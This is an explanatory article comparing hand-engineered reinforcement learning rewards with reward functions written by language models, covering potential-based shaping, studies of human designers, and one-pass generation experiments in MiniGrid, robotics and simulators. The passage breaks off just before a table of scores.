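# Reward functions written directly by language models, compared with hand-engineered rewards for reinforcement learning

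## What a reward function is and how people design one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot controlled by one, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. The reward function is the rule that produces the score after each step. Human experts have usually written and tuned this rule by hand, and the result is called a hand-engineered reward. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists reward design among the field's longstanding problems, because most designs turn out sub-optimal or lead to unintended behaviour. More recently, researchers have asked large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and able to write code, to produce the reward function from a description of the task.

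### A corridor with a charger at the end

A robot stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a charger in cell 4. The robot's *state* is the cell it is in. It has two *actions*, left and right, and going left in cell 0 leaves it in place because there is a wall. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right". The *reward function* takes a state, an action and the next state and returns a number. Here it could return 1 for the step into cell 4 and 0 for every other step. The episode ends when the robot reaches the charger.

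The robot learns to maximise the *return*, which is the total reward over the episode. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the charger takes four steps and gets a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. A robot that turns back once takes six steps and gets 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. With γ = 1, both get 1, so the return doesn't favor the faster route. The discount factor is therefore part of the task definition, even though many people treat it as a setting to tune.

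A reward given only at success or failure, like this one, is called a *sparse* reward. It defines the goal clearly but gives the learner little information. That hardly matters with five cells, because random movement soon reaches the charger. But a robot arm may have to reach, grasp, lift and place an object before it succeeds. Nearly all its early attempts score 0, however close they come. Experts therefore add intermediate rewards for getting closer to the object, touching it and lifting it. This is called *reward shaping*, and a reward that responds to progress at every step is called a *dense* reward.

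### Shaping that pays for pacing, and shaping that does not

A robot can earn more by pacing back and forth than by reaching the charger if we shape the corridor in the obvious way, by adding 1 for every step to the right. With γ = 1 for simplicity, the direct walk now returns 4 + 1 = 5. A robot that paces between cells 1 and 2 collects 1 per round trip, so it passes 5 within a dozen steps and can continue until the episode ends. This has also happened outside toy examples. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

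Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state a score Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the agent for the change in that score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the charger, so that the cells have potentials −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. With γ = 1, a step right earns 1 and a step left costs 1. A robot that wanders 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 collects 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, the same as a robot that walks straight there. Each potential along the way enters the sum once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure, so only the two ends survive:

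[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(s₍T−1₎)] = Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Here that is 0 − (−4) = 4 for any route. Pacing back and forth earns nothing.

With γ below 1, the sum becomes γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start), where T is the number of steps, and a single step can earn shaping reward without any progress. At γ = 0.9, a robot that keeps pushing against the wall in cell 0 earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4 per step. Discounted and summed forever, this comes to 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4, the same shaping total as for a robot that walks to the charger. The walking robot also earns its discounted task reward of 0.729. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes more generally, in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, that individual steps in a loop may carry positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

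The full proof is short. Let Q*(s, a) be the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)],

in words: the reward for this step plus the discounted best return from wherever the agent lands. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation. What comes out is the same equation for the shaped reward R + F, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q*(s, a). Every action in a given state has lost the same amount, so the best action is still the best. The theorem also has a converse, which Bahrpeyma restates with its qualifications: without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of added reward is sure to leave the best policies alone.

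Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, including where a time limit cuts it off. Without that rule, a robot in cell 3 when time runs out would keep 3 points of shaping reward and a robot still in cell 0 would keep none, although both failed and received 0 from the original reward.

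The theorem's assumption that the base reward R is already right matters more for the comparison with language models. The agent trains on R + F, but the designer judges it on R. If R is wrong, potential-based shaping keeps the wrong policy optimal. Müller and Kudenko note that the incentive to finish at the goal, rather than just anywhere, has to come from the base reward because a potential cannot create it. The potential, however, can be quite bad without changing which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to take the potential from a vision language model whose judgements may be wrong.

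The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, the true value of every state. The agent learned quickly when its initial value estimates were all 0.01, but it had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they were all 1 or all −1. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally over ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid, though it was much less sensitive to how the designer scaled the shaping terms. The small gain in speed may be part of why roboticists have mostly stayed with ordinary shaping.

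The theorem usually doesn't apply to a reward function written entirely by a language model. Bahrpeyma classes generated reward programs as *replacement* of the task reward, so the theorem doesn't cover them unless someone adds them to a separate base reward in the right form. The code therefore has to specify both the goal and the hints correctly. The same is true of most reward code written by experts.

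### How experts do it

In practice an expert picks some terms (progress, collisions, energy use), multiplies each by a weight, adds them up, trains an agent, watches what it does, changes the weights and trains again. Researchers sometimes call this "graduate student descent", according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated versions of the process. Stated formally, the designer looks for the reward function R that maximises

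E[J(A(R))],

where A is the learning procedure that turns a reward into a policy and J is the score the designer really cares about. A is inside the formula. A reward function is good or bad *for a learning procedure*, and an expert who tunes by watching one agent is tuning for that agent.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the reward functions in 19 published papers on self-driving. At least 13 of the 19 rewarded rules of thumb about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Eight of the ten papers it examines closely use reward shaping, and none of those eight separates the shaping from the true objective or discusses whether it changes the best policy.

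A simple test compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The returns could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed the higher return.

The two that passed did badly on a harder test, which asks how much crash risk a reward function accepts before staying parked scores better than driving. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −10 for a crash. Then driving breaks even at one crash per successful trip. Knox and colleagues worked out the equivalent figure for each published reward in kilometres per collision. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and the strictest of them would approve a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager.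 (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

One argument for lenient crash penalties is that, under a large penalty, a beginner agent may correctly learn that it gets more reward by not driving, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that a better starting policy, or a temporary and openly declared shaping term, would solve that problem without building a tolerance for crashes into the objective. This seems right, but it requires keeping the objective separate from the shaping terms, and the eight shaped rewards combined them.

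All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that designers may catch and patch them while watching the agent. A reward function coded from a description in one pass doesn't get this check.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people design reward functions. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent one. They then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to design a reward function for an agent in a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. A reward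 function for this task has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. All but 3% of participants shaped the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the sparse one. For 53% of participants, the final reward function failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of food and water its best policy was worse than the best policy for the true goal. The share of valid rewards fell from 83% with food and water in adjacent corners to 47% with them in opposite corners. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already described how designers check a reward against the situations they happen to think of, and the agent later meets others.

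The most common cause was misunderstanding what a reward is. About 83% of participants chose rewards by ranking how good each state seemed. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for neither. The ranking looks defensible, but the agent adds rewards up, so its best policy under those numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, staying hungry and collecting 0.3 per step. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. Language models learned from text that people like these wrote, so an obvious check is whether they make the same mistake.

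Booth and colleagues also measured how much a reward function's quality depends on the learner. They ranked 5,196 reward functions for the grid world by how well a simple algorithm did under each, changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward function led to an average score of 232,055 with one deep learning algorithm and 107 with another. Of the 22 human designers who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did clearly better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. These results come from one toy domain and one-hour sessions, so the exact figures may not generalize, but the overall pattern fits what Knox and colleagues found in published work.

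*Reward hacking* is earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The fault lies in the reward function, which the agent has maximised correctly.

### Where a language model comes in

A language model can enter this process in quite different places.

- **As the judge.** The model looks at behaviour, in text or in images, and scores it or says which of two attempts is better. Its judgement takes the place of a score from the environment.
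- **As the author of one draft.** The model reads a description of the task, often with the environment's source code, and writes the reward function as a program. An agent then trains on that program as it stands. This is a *one-pass reward*.
- **As the author inside a search loop.** The model writes many candidate programs, a separate agent trains on each, and the model revises the best ones in the light of the results.

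The subject here is reward functions that a language model writes in one pass, with model judges and search loops included for comparison. The distinction matters because single drafts vary so much. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents one round of a search loop in which a model wrote eight reward functions for a button-pressing robot, all of which passed the code checks. The best produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. A search loop keeps the best of the eight, while someone who asks for a single reward gets one of them without knowing which.

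A human expert's published reward is normally also the result of a search, though a slower and mostly unrecorded one. Comparing it with a language model's first draft therefore compares a finished reward with an unrevised one, which is fine if everyone knows that. To show that one *designer* is better than the other, an experiment has to hold several things equal. Both designers need the same task description, the same variables and the same access to the environment's code, and neither should be shown the reward that ships with the benchmark, although a model may have seen it in its training data. Both need the same number of training runs to learn from, even if that number is zero. The agents need the same algorithm, settings and training time, and the experiment should preferably be repeated with other algorithms, since the expert probably tuned the reward to a particular one. The *ground-truth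 reward*, which is the score used to compare the results, should not be the expert's own shaped reward, because that would give the expert an advantage unrelated to the task.

The number of training runs is the hardest of these to match. It is easy to calculate for an automated method. For example, five rounds of ten candidates, each trained for a million steps, take 50 million steps. Almost nobody records it for human experts. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described even its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step, let alone how many versions came before. So when a one-pass reward performs as well as a hand-engineered one, it has usually had less feedback from training, and when it performs worse, the expert's extra attempts may explain some of the gap.

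## How a language model writes a reward function in one pass

In the one-pass method, someone writes a prompt describing the task and the environment, and the language model replies with a reward function in Python. A program checks that the function runs, and then an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses it to train an agent.

### The procedure in a grid world

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested this procedure mainly on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that researchers use as a benchmark. In one of them, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a goal square on the other side. MiniGrid pays nothing until the agent gets there. On an 8-by-8 grid, agents that learned from this sparse reward alone reached the goal in about 2% of episodes, so there is plenty of room for a language model to help by writing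 intermediate rewards. It goes like this:

1. The prompt explains the task in plain English, lists the information that the function may use, and adds some advice on reward design.
2. The model (in most of the experiments Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025) returns a function with a fixed name and fixed inputs.
3. A checking program runs the function on dummy inputs in a *sandbox*, a closed-off space where code can use only a few harmless operations such as taking a minimum or the length of a list. If the function crashes, the error message goes back to the model, which gets up to three more attempts.
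4. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm, trains an agent on the function for 3,000 episodes.

The retries in step 3 are not a search loop, because they respond to errors in the program before any agent has trained. Requesting several functions at once and discarding those that crash is not a search loop either, for the same reason. *PROF* (2025) and *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) do this in the drafting stage of their larger systems to handle undefined variables and similar errors.

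Calling the language model is cheap. Wang and colleagues logged 466 calls to three models, including two much larger than Haiku, and estimate that they cost $9.49 in total, or about two cents per call.

### A function for a key, a door and a goal

Here is a short reward function for DoorKey in the format that Wang and colleagues use. Its two bonuses are the same size as those in one of Haiku's first drafts, which also had other terms.

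```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    total = reward
    if info["carrying_type"] == "key" and "key" not in state:
        total += 0.2
        state["key"] = True
    if "opened door" in info["event_text"].lower() and "door" not in state:
        total += 0.25
        state["door"] = True
    return total, state
```

The training program calls this function after every step. The first line lists its inputs. `obs` is the 7-by-7 patch of the grid that the agent can see, `action` is the number of the action it just took, and `reward` is MiniGrid's own reward for the step. `terminated` is true if the episode ended for a reason within the task, and `truncated` is true if time ran out. `info` is a dictionary (a list of named entries) with facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. `state` is another dictionary, empty at the start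 of each episode, in which the function can store values for later steps.

The line `total = reward` starts the total at MiniGrid's own reward, which is 0 on every step except the one that reaches the goal. Without this line, the agent would get no reward for going on to the goal after opening the door.

In the next three lines, if the agent is carrying a key and the notes contain no entry called "key", the function adds 0.2 to the reward and makes that entry. On the following step the agent is still carrying the key, but the entry now exists, so the function adds nothing. The three lines after that do the same for the door, adding 0.25 if the words "opened door" appear in a short text description of what just happened. The last line returns the reward and the notes.

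Without the notes, the agent would collect a reward of 0.2 on every step with the key in hand, or 20 over a hundred steps, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal. It could also collect 0.25 repeatedly by closing and reopening the door. This is the same problem as the robot pacing in the corridor. With the notes, an agent that never reaches the goal can get at most 0.45 in an episode.

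One-time bonuses still lack the potential-based form that guarantees the best policy stays the same. Wang and colleagues point out that such a bonus can change which route the agent takes. For example, if the door were already open, the 0.2 would still send the agent after a key it doesn't need, as long as the delay reduced its later reward by less than 0.2. The agent also sees its patch of the grid but not the notes, so two situations that look the same to it can give different rewards. That probably matters little with two bonuses, but more with many.

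### From judging behaviour to writing code

Within about a year, researchers moved from using language models as judges to having them write reward functions as free-form code. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3 as a judge during training. Each prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, what the agent had just done, and a question about whether this met the objective. One hand-written program turned the agent's behaviour into text, and another turned the model's answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

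Using a language model's labels as the reward let users train agents towards objectives that are hard to write as a formula, such as being a "versatile" negotiator. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. A user might want an agent that refuses anything below 30%. Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 one labelled example with a short explanation, and it labelled new proposals accurately. When they removed the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32% on average.

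A language model that judges outcomes must evaluate every new one, and training can involve millions of them. Kwon and colleagues had a limited budget for GPT-3 and collected its answers beforehand in the simpler games. Nobody can read or edit the rule behind the answers either, because it stays inside the model.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, moved the model's work to before the behaviour starts. They wrote a set of reward terms by hand for each type of robot and had GPT-4 fill in the numbers. The reward has the form

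R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · n(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)),

where each rᵢ measures how far some quantity is from its target ψᵢ, n turns that gap into a penalty that is 0 when the gap is 0, and wᵢ is a weight. For the height h of a robot's torso, r is simply h − ψ.

An example from the project page of *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* shows how little the model has to write. For the instruction "Sit like a dog", the model set the torso height to 0.15 metres, the upward tilt to 45 degrees and the height of all four feet to 0. The robot's torso is about 0.3 metres high when it stands. With a weight of 1 and a squared penalty, the height term penalises standing by (0.30 − 0.15)² = 0.0225 per step, and the penalty falls to zero when the robot sits at the right height.

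GPT-4 wrote the reward code in two stages. It first filled in a form describing the motion in words ("the torso should pitch upward at … degrees"), then translated the form into code. When Yu and colleagues skipped the form and asked GPT-4 to open a drawer, it often rewarded the drawer being open but omitted a reward for moving the hand toward the handle. Filling in the form first helped prevent this ordinary shaping mistake.

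The robot then followed the reward by planning, without reinforcement learning. At each moment a program searched for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, the robot carried out the first action, and the program planned again. A user could therefore watch the result immediately and ask for changes in plain language. But someone had to write the terms and the form for each type of robot, and GPT-4 could not add missing terms. The terms also could not change over time, as in "first do this, then do that". Yu and colleagues thought that restricting GPT-4 to prewritten terms helped stability, and they named getting language models to write rewards reliably from scratch as an important next step.

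Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took that step in *Text2Reward*. They described the environment to GPT-4 as a compact outline in Python. The outline includes a robot with two fingers and a gripper position, a cube with a position and a velocity, and a function called `check_grasp` that reports whether the robot is holding an object. GPT-4 then wrote the reward function as free-form code, including calculations over the hundreds of surface points that describe an office chair. Yu and colleagues' format treats each object as a single point, which doesn't work well for pushing a chair.

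Free-form code can also use *if* statements, which allow a reward to come in stages. In the benchmark's expert reward for lifting a cube, the robot earns points for the cube's height only while it is gripping the cube. GPT-4's one-pass version added up distance, grasp and height terms that were always active. To test how much the stages matter, Xie and colleagues removed every *if* statement from the expert rewards for six tasks, keeping only the sums. The stripped rewards did about as well as GPT-4's one-pass code on the three easier tasks but failed on the three harder ones. Since experts had written all the terms, the failures came from the sum-only format.

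GPT-4 didn't always divide the reward function into stages, even though the prompt recommended nested *if* statements. It separated the stages more clearly when the prompt also included one example, an expert-written reward function for a different task. GPT-4 still wrote the new reward function in one pass.

By 2026, researchers were using one-pass generation as a baseline for newer methods. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), the baseline gives a language model the environment's raw source code and a task description, then uses the first reward function the model writes.

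### What the prompt has to contain

Giving the language model the environment's source code takes the least work for the user, because nobody has to write a description. But Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, point out that the code may be proprietary or too complicated to follow, and that physical environments have none. Their system uses a plain-language description instead.

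A learning agent usually receives its observations as a list of numbers, 4 for a pole balanced on a cart and 75 for the simulated humanoid that Cardenoso and Caarls used. A reward for running forward has to use the number that represents forward speed. Their system therefore prompts a model to match each position in the list to a name before prompting for a reward. Users can avoid reading code, but somebody still has to know what the numbers mean. Cardenoso and Caarls found no official documentation for their simulator's environments, so they adapted the manual of a related one and filled the gaps from the source code.

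The outline in *Text2Reward* sits between these two. An expert writes it once for an environment, and anyone can reuse it for new tasks there.

Most prompts also contain advice on reward design, which affects the comparison with human experts. The prompt that Xie and colleagues used for robot arms lists the usual ingredients of such a reward: the distance from the gripper to the object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal, a penalty for large movements, and any extra constraints that the task implies. This is much of what an engineer learns from experience. Researchers who know what good rewards look like usually write such advice, so a reward function that GPT-4 writes from it in one pass still involves some hand-engineering.

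A prompt can also include the user's preferences. In an example from *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, a household robot has to move apples and eggs from a table to a sink. The user wants it to keep clear of a stool and to alternate between apples and eggs. Alternating depends on which item the robot picked up last, so the reward function needs a record of that. The prompt forbids global variables, which are a common place to keep such a record, so the function has to get this information through its inputs.

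### Errors that crash and errors that don't

Xie and colleagues read 100 reward functions that GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) had written in one pass. Of these, 87 had no coding errors. Six used a property that belonged to a different kind of object, three used a property that did not exist, and one imported the wrong function from a package. The other three had faulty syntax or mismatched array sizes. GPT-4 could evidently write Python, and most of its mistakes were about this particular environment, which it knew only from the prompt. Running the code and returning the error messages to GPT-4 reduced the error rate from about 10% to nearly zero.

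Some mistakes get past this kind of check because they don't cause an error. MiniGrid numbers its actions from 0 to 6: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. Wang and colleagues found that some functions written from their basic prompt, which only summarised the interface, got these numbers wrong. For example, a function that treats 0 and 1 as compass directions can reward the agent for turning on the spot, and Python will still run it because both are valid numbers.

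They also found functions that read entries of `info` that the documentation doesn't mention. If an entry is missing, the function shown earlier stops with an error because it uses square brackets, as in `info["carrying_type"]`. Haiku's own draft used `info.get("event_text", "")`, which returns an empty string instead. That entry did exist, but if it hadn't, the function would have run without an error and never given a bonus. Someone looking at the agent's failure to learn would then have blamed the size of the bonuses or the learning algorithm.

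Wang and colleagues then wrote a complete description of the interface. It lists the meaning of all seven action numbers, the code for every object, colour and door position, and each `info` entry that is guaranteed to exist, with an instruction to use no other entries. They tested it on two MiniGrid tasks with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Every function they evaluated passed the checks, with no wrong action numbers or undocumented entries.

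This suggests that many interface errors are errors in the prompt, which are easy to fix. But the result covers only functions that had already passed the validator. DeepSeek's count excludes 29 rejected attempts at later revisions, 11 of which were rejected for importing packages against instructions. The evidence about the basic prompt comes from reading a selection of functions, so there is no error rate to compare with the clean result.

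A longer description doesn't always produce a better reward function. In a test with Haiku that also allowed revisions after short training runs, Wang and colleagues removed the text descriptions of events, such as "opened door", from both the prompt and the function's inputs. The success rate hardly changed on DoorKey but rose from 55% to 87% on KeyCorridor, a harder task with a corridor of rooms. The functions written with event texts seemed to contain overly specific rules, while those written without them relied more on the agent's position and what it was carrying. The gain may be partly luck, since there were five runs per condition and results varied enormously between runs, but it is still a reason to test an interface before adding to it.

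### Code that runs and goals that are right

Even with the complete description and every function passing the checks, agents trained on the models' first drafts had average success rates from 52% to over 99%, depending on the model and the task. The checks test only whether a function accepts the right inputs and returns a number, not whether it rewards what the user wanted.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a reward function that would make a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, lie down. GPT-4 wrote one that penalises the height and speed of the torso and the effort of the joints. The code is tidy and correct, but neither it nor the instruction specified which way up the robot should be. After watching the trained robot, a user had to add that its torso should be the other way up.

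A reward function can also look wrong in the code and still produce the intended behavior. For a one-legged robot that was supposed to do a back flip, GPT-4 wrote a line that rewards the speed of the foot joint and added a comment that this speed means the robot is flipping. But a robot can bend its ankle quickly without turning over, and no other line in the function measures the body's rotation. A careful reviewer would probably have rejected it. Xie and colleagues trained an agent on it, watched 100 attempts and counted them all as successful back flips.

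## Putting goals and trade-offs into the reward

Most reward functions have to balance several things the user cares about. Whoever writes the function chooses what to measure and how much each measurement counts. A request in plain language usually specifies what to measure much better than how much each measurement should count.

### Features and weights

Many reward functions are weighted sums:

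r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a *feature*, a number that the program computes from the situation, and each w is its *weight*. Take a simulated pandemic in which an agent sets the lockdown level at every step, from stage 0 (no restrictions) to stage 4. One reward function for this task is

r = −10C − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02|Δs|,

where C is the fraction of the population that is critically ill, s is the stage and Δs is the change in stage since the last step. Having 1% of people critically ill costs 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per step. One step at stage 4 also costs 0.1, and so do five one-stage changes. The weights are in effect exchange rates. Only their ratios matter, because doubling all of them doubles every return and leaves the best policy the same.

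A weighted sum can express nonlinear trade-offs because its features can be nonlinear. Raising the stage number to the power of 1.5 makes the penalty for stage 4 eight times the penalty for stage 1, whereas a linear penalty would make it four times.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose that designers choose features by listing their objectives and asking why each one matters, until only the objectives that matter for their own sake remain. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are ways of saving time, so the feature should be trip time in seconds. This would remove many of the rules of thumb that Knox's earlier review found in rewards for self-driving cars. The procedure doesn't guarantee good measurements, though. For "minimize collisions", Shi and Knox suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk (how suddenly the acceleration changes), which would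 also penalise a car that brakes hard to avoid a child. Their paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

Weights are harder to put into words. The instruction "Public health comes first, but don't impose a harsh lockdown to prevent a few cases" names the right features but gives no weights. The right weight also depends on the units. If the program measures critical illness as a percentage instead of a fraction, the weight on critical illness has to fall from 10 to 0.1.

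Ordinary language can also obscure how extreme a weight is. A second reward function for the same simulator adds a political penalty for tightening the rules while few people are infected. If nobody is infected, raising the stage by one is penalized by 10, the same as 100 steps at the strictest lockdown or one step with the whole population critically ill. In a plain-language description of this objective, the agent should be "very hesitant" about adding restrictions when infections are low, but nobody could work out the size of the penalty from that phrase.

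Even an exact weight may not produce the expected behaviour. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows, using rewards that combined several kinds of quality. Giving correct syntax 60% of the weight lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. Steering through the weights failed completely with a Llama model and worked partly with a Qwen model.

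### Describing the goal to Gemini 3

Both pandemic rewards come from an experiment by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. They tested how well Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in a preview version, could write a reward function without any feedback from training. They used three simulators, in which earlier researchers had studied reward hacking, and two ground-truth rewards for each:

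- **Pandemic lockdowns.** The agent sees 312 numbers and acts for 192 steps. The two objectives are the ones above, with and without the political penalty.
- **Insulin dosing.** The agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient for 5,760 steps. The health objective penalises unhealthy blood sugar and insulin use. The cost objective adds up the price of insulin and the expected hospital bills from low blood sugar. Both include a penalty of 10 trillion if the patient dies.
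- **Motorway traffic.** The agent controls the acceleration of ten self-driving cars among other vehicles. One objective combines speed, safe distances and smooth driving. The other is just the average speed of all vehicles.

Gemini 3 wrote one-pass rewards from three prompts. All three described the task and the simulator's variables, and the first contained nothing else. The second added a "realistic" description of the kind a careful stakeholder might write, with goals, outcomes to avoid and some advice on trade-offs. The third added a very detailed description of the ground-truth formula in words, often including its exchange rates. A language model wrote both kinds of description from the formula or a summary of it, without input from real stakeholders.

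To score the results, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, had introduced. A *trajectory* is the full record of one episode. The coefficient measures how similarly two reward functions rank the same trajectories. Four trajectories, for example, make six pairs. If the two functions order five pairs alike and one pair differently, the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A score of 1 means the same ranking, −1 the reverse ranking, and about 0 no relation. The full formula also allows for ties:

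(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P counts the pairs ordered alike, Q the pairs ordered differently, and X and Y the pairs that only one of the two functions ties.

Muslimani and colleagues designed the coefficient so that designers could check a draft reward function against a person's own ranking before training. They tested it with 11 practitioners on the food-and-water grid world where many of Booth and colleagues' participants had made mistakes. Practitioners who could see the coefficient were 41% more successful at picking reward functions that led to good policies.

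Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score, but other kinds of shaping can. A draft with sensible one-time bonuses may therefore lose points even if an agent could learn the task well from it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared rankings of 500 trajectories, which make 124,750 pairs, and repeated the procedure three times. For insulin with the realistic description, Gemini 3's one-pass rewards scored .27 on the health objective and .79 on the cost objective. If there are no ties, a score of .27 means the two functions agree on about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard error was .29, so individual drafts must have varied widely.

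The detailed descriptions often didn't help. On the insulin health objective, Gemini 3 scored .16 with no description of the goal, .27 with the realistic description and .21 with the detailed one. On the more complicated objective in each simulator, neither description brought the score above .4. But a description in words seems to be enough when the objective involves no trade-offs. When the objective was average speed, Gemini 3 scored .67 with no description, .94 with the realistic one and 1.00 with the detailed one.

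The detailed insulin description may have failed partly because it equates one unit of insulin with one unit of "squared transformed glucose risk" without giving the formula for the transformation. Under that formula, a blood sugar of 50 mg/dL carries about 16 times the penalty of one of 180. Someone who doesn't know the formula can't work out how to weigh insulin against blood sugar.

That explanation doesn't work for the simpler pandemic objective, because its detailed description included the exchange rates worked out above, with 1% of people critically ill equal to the strictest lockdown and 0.2% equal to a one-stage change. Gemini 3 still scored .58, compared with .68 from the realistic description, though with a standard error of .19 this doesn't show that the numbers made things worse. Gemini 3 may have added its own terms to help the agent learn, which would lower the coefficient,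 but we can't tell from the scores alone.

### Getting the weights from comparisons

Most people can't name the right weight for critical illness, but they can say which of two outcomes they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a method on this, called Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification, or EARS. It never runs the simulator while making the reward:

1. **Agree on features.** Two instances of Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, go through a fixed sequence of prompts. They list what people might care about, drop whatever the simulator's variables can't measure, and write a Python function for each remaining item.
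2. **Estimate the ranges.** Gemini 3 estimates the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach in an episode. A lockdown stage from 0 to 4 over 192 steps, for example, gives a total from 0 to 768.
3. **Invent trajectories.** A program draws random totals from these ranges. An imagined trajectory is only a short list of totals, and it may be physically impossible.
4. **Ask for a preference.** The program looks for a pair that differs in at most two features and on which the weights still under consideration disagree most. A person or a language model then chooses the better of the two.
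5. **Narrow down the weights.** The program looks for weights that fit all the answers so far, then returns to step 3.

Suppose that under policy A an average of 0.3% of people are critically ill and the average lockdown stage is 2, while under policy B the averages are 0.8% and stage 1. Someone who prefers A thinks an extra half a percentage point of critical illness is worse than one extra stage, so a full point is worse than two. If A's average stage were 3 instead and the same person preferred B, half a point would be less bad than two extra stages, so a full point would be less bad than four. We can infer from these two choices that the person's exchange rate is between two and four stages per percentage point, without asking them for a number.

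Shi and Knox propose a similar procedure for the weights, but would choose each question so that the answer cuts the remaining possibilities roughly in half. The number of questions then grows in proportion to the number of features times the logarithm of the required precision. They also see never repeating a question as an advantage. But their method treats every answer as final, so one careless answer can permanently rule out the right weights, and no later question would reveal the mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested one version of EARS that assumes perfect answers and another that allows for noisy ones.

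In the most practical version, Gemini 3 also makes the comparisons. It reads the realistic or the detailed description, and the majority of three replies decides each pair. The scores for five of the six objectives were:

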